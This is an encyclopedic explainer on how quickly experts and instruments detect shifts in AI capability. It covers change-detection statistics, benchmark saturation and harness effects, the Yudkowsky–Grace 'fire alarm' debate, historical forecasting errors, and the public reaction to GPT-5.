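# Early detection of AI capability shifts and the limits of expert self-assessment

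## What counts as a capability shift and as noticing one

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude improve with each release, and when a new model is released, nobody, including its developer, knows everything it can do. People find out by using it, testing it and arguing over the results, which can take hours or years. Work on early detection examines how soon people recognise that AI systems can do something new or have begun to improve faster, and how often they believe this has happened when it hasn't. The evidence comes partly from human judgement, especially that of experts and people who work with AI every day, and partly from instruments such as standard tests and trend lines. Governments and AI developers tie safety measures to both, so it matters how late each detects a change and how often each is wrong.

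### Level, rate and threshold

A capability shift is a change in what AI systems can do. It can be a higher level of performance, a change in the rate of improvement, or the crossing of a threshold. A runner who needed an hour for ten kilometres last spring and needs fifty minutes now has reached a higher level. If she used to take a minute a year off her time and now takes off a minute a month, her rate of improvement has changed, even if she is still slow. If a race admits only people who run the distance in under 45 minutes, she crosses a threshold on the day she runs 44:50, though she may be barely faster than the week before.

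Each kind of shift requires different evidence. One good test can reveal a new level. A change of rate takes several results from before the change and several from after it, so observers will nearly always see it later. Recognising that a threshold has been crossed depends on somebody having defined it in advance. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and the researchers checked and revised, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest thresholds such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind long forecasts. The researchers are wary, however, of treating such thresholds as automatic triggers for action. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that were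 meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these events, in part because people dispute what a threshold means just as a system crosses it.

Whether a shift looks sudden can also depend on how performance is scored. Sarma and colleagues point to work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo on abilities that seemed to emerge abruptly in larger models. The jump was sharp under all-or-nothing scoring, but the same improvement was smooth when the researchers scored the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so an observer could have seen the ability developing.

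### Noticing as a detection problem

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys a theory of noticing change that engineers use to monitor power grids and statisticians use to watch for epidemics. Observations arrive one at a time. They follow one probability distribution, $f_0$, up to some unknown moment, and another, $f_1$, afterwards. The observer has to choose a rule that uses only the data so far to declare that the change has happened.

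A standard rule, CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. Each observation $x$ adds $\log(f_1(x)/f_0(x))$, which is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. CUSUM resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold $b$. Raising $b$ reduces false alarms (reported shifts that did not take place) but lengthens the detection lag (the time between a shift and the moment someone recognises it on evidence).

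No cleverer rule escapes this trade. If $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms that the observer will tolerate, and $\alpha$ is small, then the average delay, for a change at the least convenient moment, cannot fall much below

$$\frac{|\log \alpha|}{D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)},$$

where $D$ measures how different the two distributions are. Because $\alpha$ enters through a logarithm, a tenfold cut in false alarms adds a fixed number of observations to this bound instead of multiplying it by ten. Small changes are much more expensive. When the average of normally distributed readings moves, $D$ grows with the square of the movement, so a change half as large takes four times as many observations to confirm.

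The bound is measured in observations, so the lag in calendar time depends on how often observations arrive. In a worked example by Xie and colleagues, detection lagged the change by 60 samples, while a lower threshold set off a false alarm instead. A lag of 60 samples is two months with daily data and one second at 60 readings a second. For the AI frontier, the observations are mostly new models, which arrive weeks or months apart. The classical theory also assumes that the observer knows what the data will look like after the change. Nobody watching AI knows that, so real lags should be longer than the ideal ones.

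*Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019), which applies the theory to cameras, includes the extreme case in which false alarms are unlimited. The best rule is then to declare a change at the first frame. A commentator who calls every release a leap is following this rule, and although he has no detection lag, his readers learn nothing from his calls. Someone who never believes in a leap raises no false alarms but has the longest possible lag. So a correct early call proves little until we know how many other calls the same person or instrument made.

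The right threshold depends on how harmful a missed shift is compared with a false alarm, and people disagree about this in ways that statistics can't settle. The RAND review holds that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is substantially worse than building test facilities too early, which favors a low threshold. It also gives the opposing argument that premature regulation burdens small firms and open-source projects and prevents research that nobody can count.

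An analyst who looks back over a finished series can often date a break closely, but that date doesn't establish when anyone could have known about the shift. This distinction from the theory also matters for the record of AI.

### Capability and use

All this assumes that the observer is watching the right series. AI has several, and they move at different times. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the existence of a capability (usually inside the company that built the system), its deployment in products and workflows, and its measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between these can be long. American manufacturing as a whole did not see productivity gains from electricity until two to four decades after factories began adopting it. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a service is much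 easier than reorganising a firm around it.

Leading indicators change before or as a capability reaches the wider world. They include test results, the computing power that developers buy for training, and the share of AI research that AI systems carry out. Lagging indicators, such as employment, wages and output per worker, change only after people have put the capability to use. Flat employment is therefore weak evidence that AI capabilities have not advanced. Danish labour-market data through early 2024, which the RAND review cites, showed minimal effects, but one would expect that equally if the tools were of little use or if firms had barely begun to adapt to them. Leading indicators can also mislead, by raising false alarms. Developers need computing power to build better models, but a surge in spending on it does not guarantee that the models will improve.

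Some disagreements about AI disappear when forecasts of capability are separated from forecasts of economic effects. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### Benchmarks, saturation and harnesses

The most common leading indicator is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Benchmarks become less useful for this as the leading models' scores converge near the top. When MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many of the leading models that followed scored within a few points of each other in the high 80s.

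A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) test for this by checking whether the gap between the top score and the fifth-best is larger than the measurement noise. If it is not, and the scores are also close to the ceiling, the benchmark is saturated. If the scores bunch together well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again. A benchmark can saturate before models reach the human score, and models can pass that score and still differ from one another.

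By this measure, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks showed saturation, and older ones did so more often. That share is uncertain, because when the researchers changed how much weight the noise estimate gives to the size of a test, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, though their ranking hardly changed. They also found that expert curation helps a benchmark last and that keeping the questions private does not, but only four of the 60 had private questions, so the evidence for the second finding is weak.

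A saturated benchmark cannot show further shifts. A benchmark can also show a shift that did not happen, if its questions leak into a model's training data. GPT-4 guessed missing answer options in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which raised the suspicion that the questions were in its training data.

Elicitation and the test harness can both change a model's score more than one would guess. Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts. The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what happened when OpenAI's engineers let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In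 one game, no frontier model (a model at or near the highest capability of its date) on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. With the new harness, Sol solved all six levels. The model itself hadn't changed, so the official test had missed a capability it already had.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured a similar effect on the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's memory features. Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

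ARC Prize publishes both figures because they serve different purposes. Testing whether a new model is better than the last requires using the same harness for both, while finding out what AI can do now requires the harness in which the model does best. People mixed up the two figures within days. As the technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and Sol's figure came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is a large shift but smaller than the popular comparison suggested.

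### What experts are asked to judge

Good measurement is slow and expensive, so journalists, officials and companies ask experts instead. They tend to treat three questions as one: how much AI improves the expert's own work, what AI can do now, and what it will do by some date.

A person can answer one of these questions wrongly and the others correctly. A programmer may know well which bugs a model can fix and still misjudge whether it saves her time. In one trial, participants believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A researcher may describe today's models accurately and badly underestimate next year's. A forecaster can get a date right by extending a trend line while having only a vague idea of what any current model does.

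Another problem with forecasts is that small changes in wording alter what people think they are predicting. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second question adds economic deployment to capability, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view on either question.

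### Two conditions for trusting expert intuition

Psychologists have long disagreed about when experience makes judgement reliable. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often confident judgements fail, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and nurses whose quick judgements were very good. Kahneman and Klein set out to map their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found, to their surprise, that they mostly agreed.

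Their account starts from the idea that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind something the expert has learned. This requires two conditions: an environment regular enough that some cues have a stable relation to what happens next, and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback from which to learn those cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could spot infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Long-term political forecasters, who meet neither condition, did no better than untrained newspaper readers in a study by Philip Tetlock.

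An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for checking the conditions, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one. Skill also varies between tasks within a field. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at detecting fraud, and neither they nor their clients can easily tell where the skill stops.

AI progress meets the condition of regularity in the aggregate, but much less well on individual tasks. Computing power for training has grown steadily, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training, have held up consistently. But when consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4, they did more and better work on tasks within its range and substantially worse work on tasks outside it. The paper on the experiment calls this pattern a "jagged technological frontier". Each new model moves that frontier.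 Somebody who learned last year that AI cannot do a certain task may now be wrong, and if she has stopped trying, she will get no feedback to correct her.

The quality of feedback depends on which question the expert is answering. Feedback on what AI can do now is quick and clear where the expert can check the output, and nearly absent where she cannot. Feedback on her own performance is poor, because she never sees herself do the same task without AI, and it may even mislead her. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lesson, and AI coding tools are somewhat like this. The code appears at once, so the work feels fast, but the time spent reviewing and repairing it comes later, mixed in with other work. Long-range forecasts get hardly any feedback. No forecast of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can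 do most economically valuable work as well as people) has yet come true or failed in a way that would let anyone score the field, and Sarma and colleagues caution that accuracy on short, well-defined questions may not carry over.

By this standard, an expert's judgment of current models on work she can verify rates fairly well, while anyone's sense of their own speed or of the distant future rates poorly. Where cues are weak, Kahneman and Klein would often replace the expert with a formula. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, mechanical rules outperformed human judges in 63 and did worse in only eight. But Kahneman and Klein set conditions for formulas too, including a reliable criterion, a body of similar cases and a low risk that changing circumstances will make the rule obsolete. The last condition is hard to meet in AI, where leading benchmarks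 often saturate within two years of release.

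## Past transitions that experts misjudged and the argument that no alarm will sound

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against waiting for a sign that advanced AI is close before preparing for it. People who think advanced AI is decades away sometimes propose this. Yudkowsky holds that experts can rarely tell that a major technology is near until a year or two before it arrives. He also expects people to dispute the signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI) when they appear, so that nobody will feel able to act without looking foolish.

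### The smoke-filled room

The claim about looking foolish starts from social psychology. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes an experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors told to look unconcerned. In five of the eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

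That last result is worse than it looks, because if each of three people had a 75% chance of acting, independently of the others, at least one would act in $1 - 0.25^3$, or about 98%, of groups. Someone acted in only three of the eight groups. Eight is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Yudkowsky attributes people's failure to react to signs of a fire to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to look calm while glancing at the others, and sees only calm faces. He considers a fire alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because he can't recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment.

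The participants gave a different account, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts quotes in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), a long reply to Yudkowsky. The students who stayed put said they had not taken the smoke for a fire. They thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley also leaned towards the view that people read an ambiguous event as harmless when those around them seem relaxed. In Yudkowsky's account the students sense danger and hide it, whereas in this one being in a group makes each student less likely to recognise the danger at all. The timings fit the second account a little better, since students on their own noticed the smoke in a median of under five seconds, and the first person in a group to notice it took 20.

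It isn't clear how far the result extends beyond the laboratory. The podcast Skeptoid reports a study of video footage of real public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander intervened in about 90% of the conflicts, and this happened more often when more people were present. A larger crowd makes it more likely that somebody acts even if each person hesitates more, and a street fight is much less ambiguous than vapour from a vent. Both findings may therefore be right, and groups may be slowest to react when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with AI.

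### Why no AI result would serve as an alarm

Nobody knows in advance how hard a task will be for a machine. Yudkowsky argues that, among the tasks that seem to require real intelligence, machines will first manage the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Each success is therefore evidence both that AI has advanced and that the task was easier than it looked, and observers can disagree about how much it shows of each. He thinks that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that a computer can play chess without any general method. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, impressed him more because it relied on fairly general techniques. Even so, he could not say that AGI was ten years off, because nobody has observed other civilizations reach the same point and recorded how long they then took to build AGI.

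Yudkowsky thinks researchers' own sense of their distance from AGI is no better a signal. Those who wrote that AGI was far away tended to say that they did not know how to build it, that their current work was painfully hard, and that the systems they worked with every day were stupid. But companies pay leading researchers to do whatever is hard at the time. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a result had to be before one graduate student could reproduce anything of its kind in a week, and the most common answer was five years. By then, leading researchers had moved on to new problems that felt as hard as the old ones had, even though the technology had improved.

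One can put the argument as a ratio. Let $s$ be an expert's statement that AGI is decades away. How much a listener should learn from it depends on

$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{AGI is far})}{P(s \mid \text{AGI is near})}.$$

If experts are almost as likely to say "fifty years" when an advance is two years away as when it is fifty years away, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one and the listener learns almost nothing. The CUSUM rule adds up the logarithms of such ratios, so each new statement would barely change its total. People have also said "fifty years" when it was true, and Yudkowsky does not claim that the phrase really means two years.

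He adds that the arrival date depends on what the best-informed team knows, but most experts judge it from what they themselves know. Gwern Branwen's essay *Technology Forecasting* describes a related mistake. Pessimists picture a technology as one chain of necessary steps, find a step that looks infeasible and conclude that the technology will fail, even though any other working route would be enough.

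At a conference, a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. To test how much thought lay behind their confidence, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a long silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other said that no program would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50 to 60%, and a paper that appeared within weeks of the conference reported 70%. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel had no model of progress. The Winograd forecast was correct, but only by months, as language models reached about 90% during 2019. So at least one expert did well when asked for a specific task and a short deadline.

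### Flight and fission

The claim about detection lag rests mainly on history, especially stories about Wilbur Wright and the physicist Enrico Fermi. The philosopher Toby Ord tells the same stories in his book *The Precipice*. Michael Aird checked them in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) and found each one less clear-cut than it sounds.

Wilbur Wright is supposed to have said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother Orville achieved it. The source is a speech he gave in 1908, when he was already famous. Aird points out that he may have invented the remark, improved it in memory, or said it in a moment of frustration. Tom Crouch's biography *The Bishop's Boys* (1989) makes frustration the most plausible explanation. The brothers had just come home from a bad season at Kitty Hawk, where their glider had produced much less lift than expected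 from the published tables, and Wilbur elsewhere remembered saying that men would not fly in their lifetime. That winter they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wings themselves, and their next glider flew well.

The remark supports Yudkowsky's argument in one respect, because Wright's sense of how far away flight was reflected the difficulty of his latest experiments. But it is a poor example of a forecast, because he said it privately to one person and the brothers kept working as if they didn't believe it.

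Fermi's case is better documented, though it too depends on later recollection. In 1939 he called a nuclear chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When someone asked what he meant, he said ten per cent, and his colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi ran the first reactor at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Yudkowsky presents Fermi's estimate as 90% confidence in something false. Aird answers that events with a probability of ten per cent do happen one time in ten, and that nobody can judge Fermi's calibration (the match between his stated probabilities and how often the events occurred) without seeing his other forecasts. I think the harm came from the phrase "remote possibility", because listeners would take it to mean they could stop worrying. Yudkowsky also recalls that Fermi, a year after the 1939 remark,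 put useful nuclear power fifty years away, but he has lost the citation, so that story is weak evidence.

Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) places the remark early in 1939, a few weeks after physicists learned that uranium atoms can split and before anyone had shown that splitting them releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs. By March, teams in New York and Paris had found those neutrons, and Fermi had led one of the New York experiments. For a physicist at the centre of the field, much of the lag disappeared as soon as somebody could do the decisive measurement.

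The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had seen the possibility much earlier. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of getting energy from it as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard, who soon afterwards thought of the chain reaction. Aird finds Rutherford's error less astonishing because the forecast helped bring about its own failure. A commenter on Aird's post objected that forecasting looks even less reliable if dismissing a discovery can provoke it, which seems right.

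Szilard patented his idea in 1934 but could not find an element that would make it work. In December 1938, by Rhodes's account, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, to say there was no longer any point in keeping it. He was right about the principle, but he gave up in the same month that chemists in Berlin discovered fission. In 1939 he and Fermi looked at the same evidence and drew different practical conclusions. Both wanted to be conservative, Szilard later recalled, but to Fermi that meant playing the possibility down, and to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

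Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines after Hiroshima, but governments had worked hard to hide them. Harry Truman did not know about the American bomb project while he was vice president. Aird thought the bomb was a poor guide to AI because the leading AI laboratories seemed to him, in 2020, worryingly open. They have since become more guarded about their methods, so the comparison is now closer.

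His most damaging objection is that the cases were chosen to support a point. Yudkowsky, Ord and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were making similar arguments and drew on the same few stories. Someone looking for four bad forecasts in the whole history of technology could find them whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The cases refute the claim that experts are almost never wrong, but they are little help in estimating how often experts are wrong. Estimating that requires scoring a whole set of forecasts. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) began to do this with one famous book, and forecasting tournaments now do it for AI.

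### The Industrial Revolution

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo published their main works between 1776 and 1817, during what we now call the Industrial Revolution, and none of them described it as one. The historian E. A. Wrigley argued in *Continuity, Chance and Change* (1988) that their theory ruled out such a transformation. Food, fibre, timber and most fuel came from land, and the supply of land was fixed. As the population grew, farmers would have to work poorer soil, returns would fall, and growth would eventually stop in what the economists called the stationary state.

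This was sound reasoning about an economy that ran on plants and muscle. Coal removed the constraint by supplying heat, and later motion, without taking up fields. The economists knew about coal and steam engines, but their theory did not account for what these would do to long-run growth.

They also had little overall growth to observe. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley's 1992 estimates imply that British output per head grew by about half a per cent a year or less until around 1830. Harvests and wars moved incomes by far more than that from year to year, and nobody was compiling national accounts. The theory of change detection implies that a small change in such a noisy series takes a very long time to confirm.

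The term "industrial revolution" became standard in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884, although a French diplomat, Louis-Guillaume Otto, had written of an industrial revolution in a letter of 1799 and Friedrich Engels had used the term in the 1840s. But people noticed what was happening in particular trades decades before they agreed that the whole economy had changed. Weavers and framework knitters were smashing machines by the 1810s, and writers of the 1830s described the factory system at length.

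### Alarms that sounded too early

In all these cases, experts were too slow. When Yudkowsky's essay appeared, a reader on the discussion site MetaFilter asked whether AI had the opposite problem, since people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

Several early AI researchers expected progress to come much sooner than it did. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first programs that could prove theorems in logic, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life*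 magazine quoted him as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted.

These men misjudged AI even though they knew as much about it as anybody alive. Yudkowsky's own selection argument explains a good deal of their error. Their programs proved theorems and played board games, which people find hard, and they took this for progress towards general intelligence. But their success was largely evidence that those tasks suited computers. Seeing, moving about and understanding ordinary language proved far harder.

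False alarms can delay detection of the next real shift. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI research had not kept its promises, and funding shrank. Yudkowsky counts the memory of such "AI winters" among the reasons researchers hesitate to say that AGI might be close.

This is consistent with his claim that nobody can time a breakthrough more than a year or two ahead, since we would then expect errors in both directions. But it is evidence against any rule of thumb that a technology is nearer than the experts say.

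### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that people take fewer precautions when others are watching, but she disputes that a fire alarm normally overcomes this reluctance. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing as well. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm mostly waited for instructions, then moved quickly when a person in a warden's vest told them to go. She suspects that alarms help mainly by alerting people who are asleep or elsewhere in the building. They also give nervous people a reason to act that they can cite instead of their own fear. Much of this evidence is anecdotal, but it is enough to show that a loud signal does not reliably produce agreement, even about fires.

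She also argues that people don't usually need an alarm. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few scientists and grew, despite opposition, until it led to the Asilomar conference. Small groups were investigating whether certain chemicals damaged the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed the hypothesis in 1976 and countries began to ban those chemicals. She compares this process to a possible fire, where one person asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another goes to look, and each person who speaks up makes it less embarrassing for the next.

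Like Yudkowsky, Grace weakens her case by picking her examples with hindsight. Asbestos would have supported it less well, because doctors described its effects on the lungs decades before governments banned it. Even if her examples show that concern can build without an alarm, they don't show that it builds fast enough. Grace concedes in a footnote that the coordinated moment to act on AI will probably come too late.

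She has a stronger case against Yudkowsky's prediction that people would stay in roughly the same state of uncertainty until very near the end. From 2016 to 2022, surveys gave median dates around 2060. In 2023, in the first survey she and her colleagues ran after the release of ChatGPT, the median answer to the same question was 2047. Expert opinion had hardly changed in six years, then moved thirteen years closer in one, without anything that everyone accepted as an alarm. This doesn't show that the new date is more accurate, and Yudkowsky's doubts about how experts arrive at such dates apply to it as much as to the old one.

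Grace's most practical point is that people design fire alarms in advance. They decide how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings, at a time when being cautious embarrasses nobody. She proposes doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks early, getting authoritative agreement on what they mean and what precautions should follow, and publishing how far away they are. Yudkowsky had predicted that any two people who wrote such a proposal would disagree, and the RAND review's observation that people dispute thresholds just as systems cross them supports his prediction. The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a result that could serve as an alarm, if people widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached gold-medal scores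 in July 2025 with no such agreement in place.

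## The GPT-5 launch and the public impression of a slowdown

The physicists and economists in the earlier cases were judging something that did not yet exist, whereas hundreds of millions of people could try GPT-5 in ChatGPT when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. Within about two weeks, many commentators had decided that AI progress was slowing. *New Scientist* reported that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall, and the *New Yorker* asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better. Measurements available since then indicate that the rate of improvement had not fallen.

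### The launch

Much of the anger over GPT-5 had little to do with AI progress. OpenAI had switched off its older models without warning, and Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes the result as the largest user backlash in the company's history. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, which some of them had grown attached to, and OpenAI restored it within a week. The software that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question also malfunctioned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted to reporters that the company had "screwed some things up". Platformer's columnist still thought GPT-5 was clearly better than its predecessors at coding and creative writing.

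Other critics faulted the technology itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long doubted language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". CTech (2025), an Israeli technology site, described it as perhaps not even a noticeable improvement on the previous generation.

This view reached Washington, where people who barely used AI were asking Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. An August article in the newsletter Obsolete, *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, links this view to the White House's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. That link is doubtful because Nvidia had already said in July that the government would license the sales. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that officials had decided what to do months earlier and that GPT-5 only gave them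 a talking point.

### The arithmetic of small steps

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table lists every model that set an ECI record from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using scores Epoch AI published in 2026. Gains are calculated from the unrounded scores.

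| Model | Released | ECI | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
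| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |

Ten releases raised the record by 24 points, an average of 2.4 points each. GPT-5's gain of 2.5 points was therefore ordinary, and the third largest of the ten. If nobody had released anything between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the same progress would have appeared as a single jump of 24 points.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, which comes to 2.2 points over the 58 days between o3-pro and GPT-5. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of that trend, but the measurement is too rough for this to mean much. The 90% interval for o3-pro runs from 146.0 to 151.3, so it is unclear from the index whether GPT-5 was better than o3-pro. Depending on where o3-pro's true score lies in that interval, the change could be anything from a gain of 25 points a year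 to a loss of eight. In another edition of Epoch AI's index, the gap is only 1.25 points. Nobody could have inferred a slowdown, or its absence, from one release. It is much safer to conclude that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4, since even the top of GPT-4's interval is 20 points below GPT-5.

People compare a new model with the best alternative they know. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. GPT-5 competed with models that were only weeks old, and it did not beat all of them. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that it scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, while Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released in July, scored 16%.

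Saturated benchmarks made GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 look smaller too. When Obsolete asked the *New Scientist* reporter which tests showed a smaller leap than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, he named MMLU and HumanEval, a coding test. GPT-4 had scored so close to the maximum on MMLU that no successor could match its gain over GPT-3. On HumanEval, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. GPT-5's gain in percentage points was less than half of GPT-4's, but it cut the failure rate by four-fifths.

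Progress hardly changed pace, however, on a measure that has no ceiling. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that it completes half the time. In Epoch AI's comparison of the GPT generations, the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete, which defends the pace of progress, interprets similar figures as a relative slowdown. But the first increase took 34 months and the second took 29, so the horizon doubled every 6.6 months before GPT-4 and every 6.2 months after it.

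Epoch AI also compared the generations on ordinary benchmarks and found large gains in both periods. That result deserves less weight because its researchers deliberately chose tests on which the earlier model had scored poorly, which made large gains almost certain.

### The models that people were using

More than half of the 24 points came from o1-mini and o1, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. After the GPT-5 launch, Altman wrote that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan had been using a reasoning model on a given day (quoted in Willison, 2025). With GPT-5, the shares rose to 7% and 24%. These are daily figures, so more people will have tried one at some point, but most users had missed the largest advance of the period when it happened.

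Epoch AI's score of 150 for GPT-5, about 21 points above the last version of GPT-4o, is for the model with its reasoning effort set to "high". Free users who asked an ordinary question generally got the quick version, so their impression that little had changed may have been accurate for the model they used.

The difference between versions was still large in 2026. GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model that OpenAI released in May, scores 143.6 on the ECI, against 158.7 for the full GPT-5.5. Instant's score falls between those of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so anyone who used only Instant was judging AI by a model 14 to 17 months behind the frontier.

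Zvi sees the reaction to GPT-5 as the reverse of the mistake the public made in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Technology stocks lost about a trillion dollars in value, and many people concluded that China had caught up. On the ECI, R1 scores 139.7, three points below o1, which had come out a month earlier. But R1 was free, showed its reasoning, and was probably the first reasoning model many people had tried. In both cases the reaction had more to do with price, access and expectations than with the model's capability. The name "GPT-5" raised expectations further. OpenAI could have given that name to o3, announced in December 2024, and it would then have come with a much larger jump in capability.

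Most people had even less evidence. A Pew Research Center survey in early 2025 found that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, about twice the share in 2023. Gallup found that 8% of American employees used AI at work every day in the second quarter of 2025, and 12% in the fourth. Few people could have compared successive models on work they knew well, and many who heard about a slowdown must have got the idea from headlines.

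### Gains outside everyday use

Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) reports that, at a dinner with reporters a week after the launch, Altman said models had "already saturated the chat use case" and would not get much better at it, although they were still improving rapidly in general. He had a commercial interest in saying this about a product that had disappointed people, but it is partly true of any question with a simple answer. If GPT-4o already gave the right boiling time for an egg, GPT-5 could not give a more accurate one.

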